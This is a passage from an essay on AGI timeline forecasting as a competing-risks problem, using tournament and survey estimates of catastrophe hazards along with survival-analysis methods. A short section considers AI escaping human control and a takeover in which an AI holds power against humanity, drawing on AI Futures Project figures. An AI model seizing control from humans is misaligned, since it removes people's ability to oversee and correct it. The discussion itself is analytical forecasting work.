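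A probability p over n years corresponds to a constant yearly hazard of −ln(1 − p)/n. The superforecasters' 3.85 percent over 28 years gives 0.14 percent a year, and their 9.05 percent over 78 years gives 0.12 percent. Both are roughly 0.1 percent, the lowest catastrophe hazard in the first table. Their extinction forecasts give about 0.01 percent a year.

These numbers deserve only modest trust. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members take extinction risk unusually seriously. Small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect on the tournament's participants would be smaller, but had no measurement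 of it.

Accuracy on other questions doesn't help much either. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their views about risk in 2100.

### Why 0.1 percent a year is too high

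Using the superforecasters' 0.1 percent as c would wrongly treat every mass-death event as permanently preventing AGI. If a tenth of humanity died, more than 7 billion people would be left, with most of their universities and chip designs intact.

The superforecasters thought that most mass-death events would stop far short of extinction. They gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a mass-death event by 2100 but only a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction, a ratio of about 54 to 1. For engineered pathogens the ratio was 80 to 1. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the research on nuclear war in *Extinction of the human species* and similarly thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors less able to cope with anything else. In one climate model, a war between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion people, mostly through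 famine, and leaves about 3 billion alive. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome.

The total also includes disasters caused by AI, many of which would come after AGI. The superforecasters attributed to AI 2.13 of the 9.05 percentage points for mass-death events and 0.38 of the 1 percentage point for extinction. These shares are approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. Hadshar records that one of the teams argued an AI disaster of this size would probably need AGI.

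A survey after the tournament allows an estimate of how much of the AI extinction risk follows AGI. The median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 1 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Multiplying these gives a 0.13 percent chance of both. Superforecasters put the overall chance of extinction from AI at 0.225 percent, so about 58 percent of that risk comes from futures in which AGI arrives by 2070, before the extinction. The AI experts gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2070, a 6 percent chance of extinction if it arrived by then, and a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI overall, which makes the share 60 percent. The true share is probably higher, because AGI could also arrive after 2070 and cause extinction by 2100.

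The superforecasters' extinction forecasts for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.09 percent by 2100, or about 0.001 percent a year. This is too low for c because it omits unknown dangers, extinctions caused by weaker AI, and collapses that leave survivors who never rebuild. Their forecasts reasonably support a value of c between 0.001 and 0.1 percent a year, though the upper end is very hard to defend.

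### Higher estimates and a 2026 update

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two much higher figures. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and specialists surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent. The table converts these and the tournament's figures into yearly hazards and shows the eventual shortfall if each hazard were the true c.

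| Estimate, all causes including AI | Hazard per year | Shortfall if the AGI hazard is 2% | Shortfall if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, mass-death event | 0.12% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Experts, extinction | 0.08% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Experts, mass-death event | 0.29% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.18% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
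| 2008 survey, extinction | 0.23% | 10.3% | 1.1% |

Ord gives unaligned AI a one in ten chance, which accounts for more than half of his total. Without it, his hazard falls to 0.08 percent a year, and the shortfall with long timelines falls to 3.7 percent. Most of the remaining risk comes from engineered pandemics and other new technologies. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that critics think Ord's figure for pandemics is too high, and says that such estimates in general rest on expert judgment with little data. Natural risk is the exception, because the long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, which is far too small to affect any AGI forecast.

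The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the institute polled its panel in May and June about mass-death events in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert, mass-death event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
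|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, experts gave a mass-death event from any cause a 15 percent chance by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. This risk justifies little correction to the AGI forecast, because AGI has already arrived by 2030 in that scenario and later events can't prevent it. The competing risk is at most the 1 percent for the years before 2030, and it includes only events that come before AGI and permanently end AI research.

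In the slow scenario, AGI has not yet arrived, so more of the risk could compete with it. The median expert attributed about 30 percent of the total risk in this scenario to AI. Dividing the 2 percent by that share gives a total of very roughly 7 percent by 2100, or about 0.1 percent a year. The 2022 superforecasters' figure was about the same, and it is too high as an estimate of c for the same reasons.

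### Which events belong in c

An event belongs in c if it comes before AGI and permanently prevents it, regardless of how many people die or whether AI is involved.

| Event | Does it compete with AGI? |
|---|---|
| AGI causes extinction | No, because AGI has already arrived |
| Terrorists use a weaker AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone | Yes |
| Nuclear war kills most people, and the survivors rebuild after 200 years | No, it delays AGI |
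| The same war, and the survivors never rebuild | Yes |
| Governments pause AI development for a year | No, it delays AGI |
| Governments ban AGI, and nobody ever lifts the ban | Yes |
| A government blocks the release of a new model | No |

Published risk estimates often have thresholds much too low for this purpose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Its examples of such outcomes are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and AI companies could keep operating through either. A world war is a much bigger shock, but Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, quotes a member who puts a world war at 10 million deaths, or about one person in 800. The same member cites a Metaculus forecast of a 20 percent chance of a third world war by 2050. Including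 that 20 percent in c would count a delay to AGI as an extinction.

The hardest case is an AI that falls short of AGI but still escapes human control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It uses a 75 percent chance, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, that people irreversibly lose control of AI during those months if development goes at full speed. All of that risk comes after arrival if the forecaster's milestone is the first AI, but before arrival if it is the second.

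A loss of control that comes before AGI is a competing event only if it prevents the arrival being forecast. An AI capable of holding power against humanity could presumably go on to build better AI, so AGI would still arrive, but without people in charge. Whether that arrival counts depends on the wording of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a commercially available system that most of its panelists agree is AGI, and after an AI takeover there might be no customers or panel. The takeover would then be a competing event, though it probably wouldn't be one if the forecast were only that AGI will exist.

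The same model shows why a pause should not be included in c. Under one policy, the leading company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the original path, reaching each milestone at most a year late. The chance of losing control falls from 75 to 8 percent. If losing control would prevent AGI, the pause raises the chance of reaching the final milestone from 25 to 92 percent. A forecaster who counted the pause as a competing event would wrongly conclude that it makes AGI less likely. These percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than data, but a pause would still make AGI more likely under other figures if it removed enough risk.

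Nobody can know in advance whether a ban will be permanent, so the forecaster can split its probability between permanent and temporary bans. If she gives a worldwide ban a 10 percent chance and thinks one such ban in 20 would be permanent, half a percentage point goes into the chance of a competing event and the other 9.5 points into later arrival dates. Ordinary regulation barely changes the forecast. The institute's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but a company can continue its research on a model it is not allowed to sell.

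### Danger from waiting and danger from progress

So far c has been constant, but most people who worry about catastrophe expect the risk to be higher in some decades than in others. Suppose the hazard of catastrophe adds up to 0.1 over 75 years. The chance of catastrophe would then be 9.5 percent if nothing else could happen first, which is close to the superforecasters' figure for mass-death events by 2100. The table shows how many percentage points too high the naive forecast is at year 75 when this total is spread over the period in three different ways.

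| When the risk of catastrophe falls | AGI hazard of 2% a year | AGI hazard of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first 10 years | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Evenly over 75 years | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| All in the last 10 years | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With long timelines, moving the risk from the last decade to the first makes the correction about 30 times as large. With short timelines, the correction is small if the risk is spread out but not if it falls in the next few years. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2030 and thinks the years until then are the most dangerous in history can't dismiss the correction just because her timeline is short.

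Whether short timelines help depends on what causes the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which come from a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, because every year brings another chance of it. The creation of superintelligent AI is a step risk, and waiting ten years doesn't remove the danger if people are still unprepared when they take the step.

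State risks fit the first table of this section. If AGI comes ten times sooner, the world is exposed to nuclear war for a tenth as long, and the correction shrinks accordingly. But suppose the main danger before AGI is that increasingly capable AI helps someone build a deadly pathogen. If AI progresses ten times as fast, both AGI and this danger arrive ten times sooner, and the correction stays the same. In the formula, c is then a fixed fraction k of a, so the shortfall is k/(1 + k) for every value of a. With k at one-twentieth, the shortfall is 4.8 percent, which is why 4.8 appears in the first table's last column both for hazards of 20 and 1 percent and for hazards of 2 and 0.1 percent.

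The state risks for which estimates exist are small. Using Ord's figures, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes combined. New technologies account for most of the rest of Ord's estimate, and AI is likely to speed up at least some of them. A forecaster who agrees with Ord should therefore expect c to rise as AGI approaches, so a short timeline may not keep the correction small.

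This run-up risk appears real but modest in the institute's 2026 figures. Experts put the chance of an AI-caused mass-death event by 2030 at 1 percent with rapid progress and 0.08 percent with slow progress, so they think faster progress makes such an event more likely by then. Even if every such event came before AGI and ended AI research, the correction in the rapid scenario would be about one percentage point.

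### Where forecasters really disagree

For any date this century, the forecast depends far more on the assumed AGI hazard than on the assumed catastrophe hazard. Raising the AGI hazard from 2 to 20 percent a year increases the naive probability of AGI within 25 years from 39 to 99 percent. No catastrophe hazard in the first table changes the 25-year probability by as much as 5 points.

The definition of AGI can also matter more. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. In the survey that followed, they gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor or would have transformed the economy to a similar degree. With a constant hazard, that 13 percent implies about 0.3 percent a year, and a c of 0.1 percent would eventually remove a quarter of the probability of arrival. So the correction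 is largest for people who are very skeptical of AGI, and they are the least likely to publish AGI forecasts. The superforecasters' 2022 timelines also look too late now. They had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while the experts had given 24.6 percent.

The most prominent disagreement is about whether AI will destroy humanity, and it has little to do with c. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other in four months of discussion, and that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptics and worried participants stayed about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential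 catastrophe from AI by 2100. If most of that risk would come after AGI, the two sides could agree on c without changing their estimates of the risk.

Subtracting AI from the tournament's totals supports this for mass-death events. The experts' 20 percent falls to about 8, and the superforecasters' 9 percent to about 7. The groups still disagree about extinction, where about 3 percent remains for the experts and 0.6 percent for the superforecasters. These are again differences between medians, and only some of the experts who forecast the total also forecast AI risk. Still, the pattern suggests that the two groups expect similar numbers of non-AI disasters but disagree about how many people would survive them.

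The remaining input is the chance of recovery, which the published forecasts cover least. The tournament's questions were about deaths, not whether the survivors would rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites several studies of what might help or prevent recovery from a collapse, but gives no probability for it. Suppose two forecasters accept the superforecasters' 0.12 percent a year for mass-death events and an AGI hazard of 2 percent a year. One thinks that half of those events would end AI research forever, and the other thinks that one in 100 would. Their eventual shortfalls are 2.9 percent and 0.06 percent, a nearly fiftyfold difference. They might still give almost the same forecast for AGI by 2050, because even a collapse from which people recovered would probably delay AGI past that date.

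## How to state an arrival forecast

Two forecasters who give the same probability of AGI by 2050 may disagree completely about whether civilization would recover from a collapse. Readers can see the disagreement only if the forecasters report more than one number. The numbers readers need depend on the decision they face.

### The right figure for the decision

| Decision | Figure to use |
|---|---|
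| Is it worth paying now for preparations that help only if AGI arrives by 2045? | Cumulative incidence |
| Which of two research approaches would reach AGI sooner? | No-disruption probability |
| When does a project have to finish if it matters only in worlds with AGI? | Date given that AGI arrives |

Suppose a government can spend $6 billion this year either on hospitals or on preparing its tax system for AGI. The hospitals are worth $6 billion. The preparations are worth $10 billion if AGI arrives within 25 years and nothing otherwise, so they are the better choice only if the probability of AGI arriving by then is above 60 percent. With hazards of 4 percent a year for AGI and 1 percent for catastrophe, the no-disruption probability is 63.2 percent, which makes the preparations look worth $6.3 billion. The real-world probability is 57.1 percent, so they are worth $5.7 billion, and the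 government should choose the hospitals.

The answer changes if the alternative is to save the money for 25 years, because extinction would make the savings worthless too. If every catastrophe is an extinction and none follows AGI, the government can ignore the cases in which catastrophe comes first. It should then use the probability of AGI by that year given that no catastrophe has come first, which is 66.6 percent and makes the preparations the better choice.

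A funder who compares research approaches by their real-world probabilities of AGI can misjudge which is faster. Suppose two experts each assess one approach, and both expect an AGI hazard of 4 percent a year. The first puts the hazard of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and the second at 3 percent, so their real-world probabilities of AGI within 25 years are 57.1 and 47.2 percent. The funder might prefer the first approach, although the experts think both are equally fast and the no-disruption probability is 63.2 percent for both.

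Similarly, Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* recommends treating all other causes of death as censoring when studying how obesity affects deaths from heart disease. For AGI, this works only if the choice of approach doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. If one approach involves releasing dangerous systems along the way, the funder needs to see the hazards of both arrival and catastrophe for each approach.

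### A procedure

1. Define AGI, and say who will judge whether it has arrived.
2. List the competing events, and say what makes each one permanent.
3. Divide the future into periods. For each period, give the yearly chance of AGI and the yearly chance of a competing event, assuming that neither has happened yet.
4. Go through the years in order, dividing the remaining probability among AGI, a competing event and neither.
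5. For each date of interest, publish all three totals and check that they sum to 100 percent.

The definition of AGI can change which events compete with its arrival. *Views on when AGI comes* defines AGI by its very large effects on the world, such as killing everyone. Under that definition, an extinction caused by AI could show that AGI had arrived, rather than count as a competing event.

A forecaster doesn't need a separate hazard for every competing event. Latouche, Allignol and colleagues (2013), in *A competing risks analysis should report results on all cause-specific hazards*, say that analysts may merge competing events if they are studying only one outcome. For someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive, the forecaster can therefore combine extinction and a permanent ban into one hazard. Someone deciding whether to work on preventing pandemics would want a separate hazard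 for pandemics.

The third step is the hardest, because each hazard is conditional on nothing having happened yet. To choose the hazard for 2051, the forecaster should imagine that it is 1 January 2051, civilization is intact, and nobody has built AGI. Twenty-four more years without success would suggest that the problem is harder than it looked in 2026, so her hazard for 2051 may be well below her hazard for 2027. She should also allow for wars, regulation and other events that might have slowed research by then without ending it.

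### Three periods with invented numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. Those for competing events are higher than the published estimates justify, to make their effect visible.

| Period | Chance of AGI per year | Chance of a competing event per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2036–2050 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2051–2100 | 1% | 0.1% |

These are yearly probabilities rather than continuous rates, so the forecaster needs only multiplication and addition. In 2027, AGI accounts for 4 points of probability and competing events for 0.5, leaving a 95.5 percent chance that neither has happened. In 2028, AGI accounts for 4 percent of that 95.5, or 3.82 points, and competing events for 0.48. The probability of AGI by the end of 2028 is 7.82 percent, and the chance that neither has happened is 91.2 percent. Continuing the calculation to 2100 takes 74 spreadsheet rows, one for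 each year.

| By the end of | AGI first | Competing event first | Neither | Naive probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 30% | 4% | 66% | 31% |
| 2050 | 54% | 5% | 41% | 56% |
| 2100 | 70% | 7% | 23% | 73% |

The first three figures in each row sum to 100 percent. This checks her arithmetic only if she calculates "neither" by multiplying the yearly chances that nothing happens. If she subtracts the other two figures from 100 instead, the total will be right whatever mistakes she has made. Using the naive figure for 2100 with the correct figures for the other two outcomes gives a total of 103.7 percent before rounding. A total of 100 percent doesn't show that her hazards are sensible, since any hazards will produce it if the arithmetic is right.

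A forecaster should not average the hazard of competing events over the whole century. That average is about 0.17 percent a year, and using it throughout raises the probability of AGI by 2100 from 69.7 to 71.3 percent, which reintroduces about two-fifths of the error from the naive survival curve. The probability rises because averaging moves some of the risk from the years before 2036 to later years, when AGI has already arrived in many possible histories.

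Forecasting platforms can build the check into their questions. *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* describes a format in which the probabilities of the options must sum to 100 percent. A question about 2050 could offer the options "AGI first", "a competing event first" and "neither". In Metaculus' question groups, users forecast each option separately, so the combined forecasts need not sum to 100 percent even when only one option can happen.

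The forecaster could publish the invented forecast in two sentences:

> AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, has a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035, 54 percent by the end of 2050 and 70 percent by the end of 2100. These probabilities allow for anything that might delay or prevent it. By the end of 2100, there is also a 7 percent chance that extinction, unrecovered collapse or a permanent ban has come first, and a 23 percent chance that neither AGI nor any of these has happened.

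The other two quantities need different wording. If AGI and the competing events are independent, she could write that AGI would have a 73 percent chance of arriving by 2100 "if extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent bans could not happen and nothing else changed". For the conditional date, she could write that AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, is about as likely to arrive by 2038 as later. She needs to include the 70 percent in the same sentence because, without that condition, AGI does not become more likely than not to have arrived until 2047, nine years later.

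### Publishing every hazard

The two sentences are enough for most readers, but they don't show why a forecast has changed. Suppose the forecaster lowers her probability of AGI by 2035 from 30 to 29 percent. She may have reduced the yearly chance of AGI from 4 to 3.8 percent, which is a small change of mind about technology. Or she may have tripled the yearly chance of a competing event, from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. That would be alarming, because it raises the probability that such an event happens by 2035 and before AGI from 4 to 11 percent. Either change would lower the AGI probability to 29 percent, after rounding.

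Latouche and colleagues recommend publishing results for all the cause-specific hazards and plotting all the cumulative incidence curves. Reeve and Held also recommend plotting every curve. Latouche and colleagues' example is a study of 722 leukemia patients over 50 who had stem cell transplants, some after a milder preparatory treatment than usual. The subdistribution hazard of relapse was 1.83 times as high with the milder treatment, but that figure alone doesn't show why. The cause-specific hazard of relapse was 1.56 times as high, and the hazard of dying from the treatment was half as high. More patients relapsed both because they relapsed at a faster rate and because more of them lived long enough to do so. (The researchers didn't assign treatments at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of this.)

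Latouche and colleagues wrote for researchers who compare groups of patients. Most AGI forecasts don't compare groups, but the advice still applies. A forecaster can put both hazards for each period in a small table below her two sentences, so that a reader who disagrees with one of the hazards can replace it and redo the calculation.

Publishing the "neither" column also lets readers update the forecast later. The forecaster gave AGI a 24 percent chance of arriving from 2036 to 2050, and gave a 66 percent chance that neither AGI nor a competing event would occur by the end of 2035. If neither has occurred by then, a reader who still accepts her hazards can divide 24 by 66 to get a 36 percent chance of AGI by 2050. A reader who had only the AGI column might divide by 70, the probability that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, and get 34 percent. That is too low because the 70 includes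 the 4 percent chance that a competing event had already occurred.

### Averages and medians when AGI may never come

If a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive, her average arrival date is infinite or undefined. She can still give an average for the futures in which AGI arrives, or a median for all futures. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* suggests saying which summary is being used and mentioning the chance that AGI never arrives, unless that chance is negligible.

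The overall average arrival date depends on what date is assigned to futures that have none. In the invented forecast, the average date among arrivals by 2100 is 2044, and 30 percent of the probability has no date. Assigning that 30 percent to 2100 gives an overall average of 2061, assigning it to 2200 gives 2091, and assigning it to 3000 gives a date in the 2330s. The median is 2047 in all three cases, because it depends only on when the curve reaches 50 percent.

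But a forecast can lack a median too. If the forecaster halves the chance of AGI in every period, the probability of arrival by 2100 falls to 46 percent. Her forecast then has no median this century, and whether it has one at all depends on what she expects after 2100. She can accurately say that AGI has less than even odds of arriving this century.

The same is true of any other percentile. To find one, a forecaster picks a probability and reads off the date at which the cumulative incidence curve reaches it. *A note on nonparametric quantile inference for competing risks* studies the statistics of reading dates off the Aalen–Johansen curve in this way. The original invented forecast reaches 25 percent in 2034 and 50 percent in 2047, but doesn't reach 75 percent by 2100. The forecaster should publish the 75th percentile as "after 2100, if ever".

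In February 2025, the page for Metaculus' AGI question showed something close to this. It gave the 1.7 percent probability beyond 2199 and the range for the middle half of the probability, October 2026 to April 2038. A reader who sees only the single date in the Metaculus headline of December 2026 learns nothing about the chance that AGI comes much later or never.

A published forecast should mainly give probabilities for fixed years, because every curve has a value in 2050, even one that never reaches 50 percent and so has no median. When a median exists, it can go beside them. This doesn't settle how to ask people for their forecasts, since asking for the probability by a given year and asking for the year at a given probability produced very different dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

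### What people can check afterwards

The three quantities also differ in whether anyone can later tell whether a forecast was right. The table shows this for three forecasts of AGI by 2050.

| What happens | Real-world forecast | Forecast given AGI by 2100 | Forecast assuming undisrupted science |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2040, with no disruption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AGI arrives in 2070, with no disruption | No | No, but not until 2070 | No |
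| A war in 2035 halts research, and AGI arrives in 2055 | No | No, but not until 2055 | Nobody can tell |
| No AGI by 2100, with no disruption | No | Void | No |
| Unrecovered collapse in 2040 | No | Void | Nobody can tell |
| Extinction in 2040 | Nobody is left to score it | Nobody is left to score it | Nobody is left to score it |

A real-world forecast for a fixed year can be checked at the end of that year, as long as someone is there to record the outcome. A conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition comes true. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example in which users put the chance of Alphabet's market value falling below $1 trillion at 56 percent if Bing gained at least 5 percent of the search market, and at 44 percent if it didn't. Whether Bing makes that gain determines which of the two forecasts people can test.

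Conditioning on AGI's arrival also biases scoring, because the condition and the outcome concern the same event. In the invented forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050, given that it arrives by 2100, is 78 percent. If AGI arrives in 2040, the forecast resolves as yes immediately. If 2050 passes without AGI, the forecast resolves as no if AGI arrives by 2100 and is void otherwise. Finding out which could take up to 50 years. Every forecast of this kind that can be scored by 2050 will therefore have resolved as yes, and the people who gave the highest probabilities will look best.

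Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are yes and annulment, because they bias the forecasts and give users bad incentives. The problem is worse for a forecast conditional on AGI "ever" arriving, since nobody could declare it void while civilization lasted.

If a war disrupts science, a forecast that assumes undisrupted science cannot be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the war. A platform could annul the question if a war broke out, but forecasts would then be scored only if no disruption happened, so the best-scoring answer would be the probability of AGI given no disruption. Extinction has the same effect, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

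Forecasts of the competing events are hard to check even when people survive. If governments ban AGI in 2040, nobody in 2050 can know whether the ban is permanent. A forecaster can instead give one probability that a worldwide ban will be in force at the end of 2050, and another that such a ban would last. People can check the first forecast when 2050 ends. Extinction has no similar solution, though a forecaster can add probabilities for observable warning signs, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

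### Calibration with more than one outcome

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. With competing events, this has to be true of each kind of event and at every date. Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026), in *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, propose ways of measuring it for models that predict patients' outcomes. One of their measures averages a model's predicted curves over many patients and compares the result with the true cumulative incidence, which they estimate with the Aalen–Johansen curve:

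error = Σₖ (∫ |Fₖ(t) − average predicted Fₖ(t)|² dt)^(1/2)

The integral covers the whole follow-up period and the sum covers every kind of event, so a poor forecast of one event still counts against a model that forecasts another well.

Using data from breast cancer patients, Alberge and colleagues found that an existing check based on Kaplan–Meier wrongly marked the Aalen–Johansen estimator as badly calibrated. Testing real-world AGI forecasts against a naive curve would repeat this mistake and penalize forecasters who had allowed for catastrophe.

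Most of the tested models had their largest calibration error for the rarest event. In an AGI forecast, the rarest event is usually the competing one, such as extinction. The result doesn't show that human forecasters have the same weakness, because these were statistical models trained on patient data. But it is a reason not to infer from someone's good AGI forecast that her extinction forecast is also good.

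A forecast also needs more than good calibration. The Aalen–Johansen estimator did best on Alberge and colleagues' calibration measure in a large breast cancer dataset, although it gives every patient the same curve, healthy or sick. They therefore also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and on average a forecaster scores best by giving the true probability. They add up the score over time and adjust it for censoring.

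A single history isn't enough to tell which method is correct. The invented forecast gives AGI by 2050 a 54 percent chance, and the naive calculation from the same hazards gives 56 percent. If AGI arrives by 2050, the naive forecast gets the better Brier score, 0.19 compared with 0.21, even though its method is wrong. If the hazards were exactly right, it would take about 9,000 independent histories for the correct forecast's average advantage to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Readers who want to know whether a forecaster made the naive mistake have to recalculate the probability from the forecaster's hazards.

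Forecasters can still practice on shorter questions of the same form. For example, a company that has announced a chip factory for 2029 may open it by then, cancel it first, or do neither, and the outcome will be clear within a few years. Enough questions like this would show whether a forecaster neglects cancellations when she predicts openings. They would be a weaker test of her extinction forecasts, because accuracy on the early questions in the 2022 existential-risk tournament was almost unrelated to forecasts of risk by 2100.
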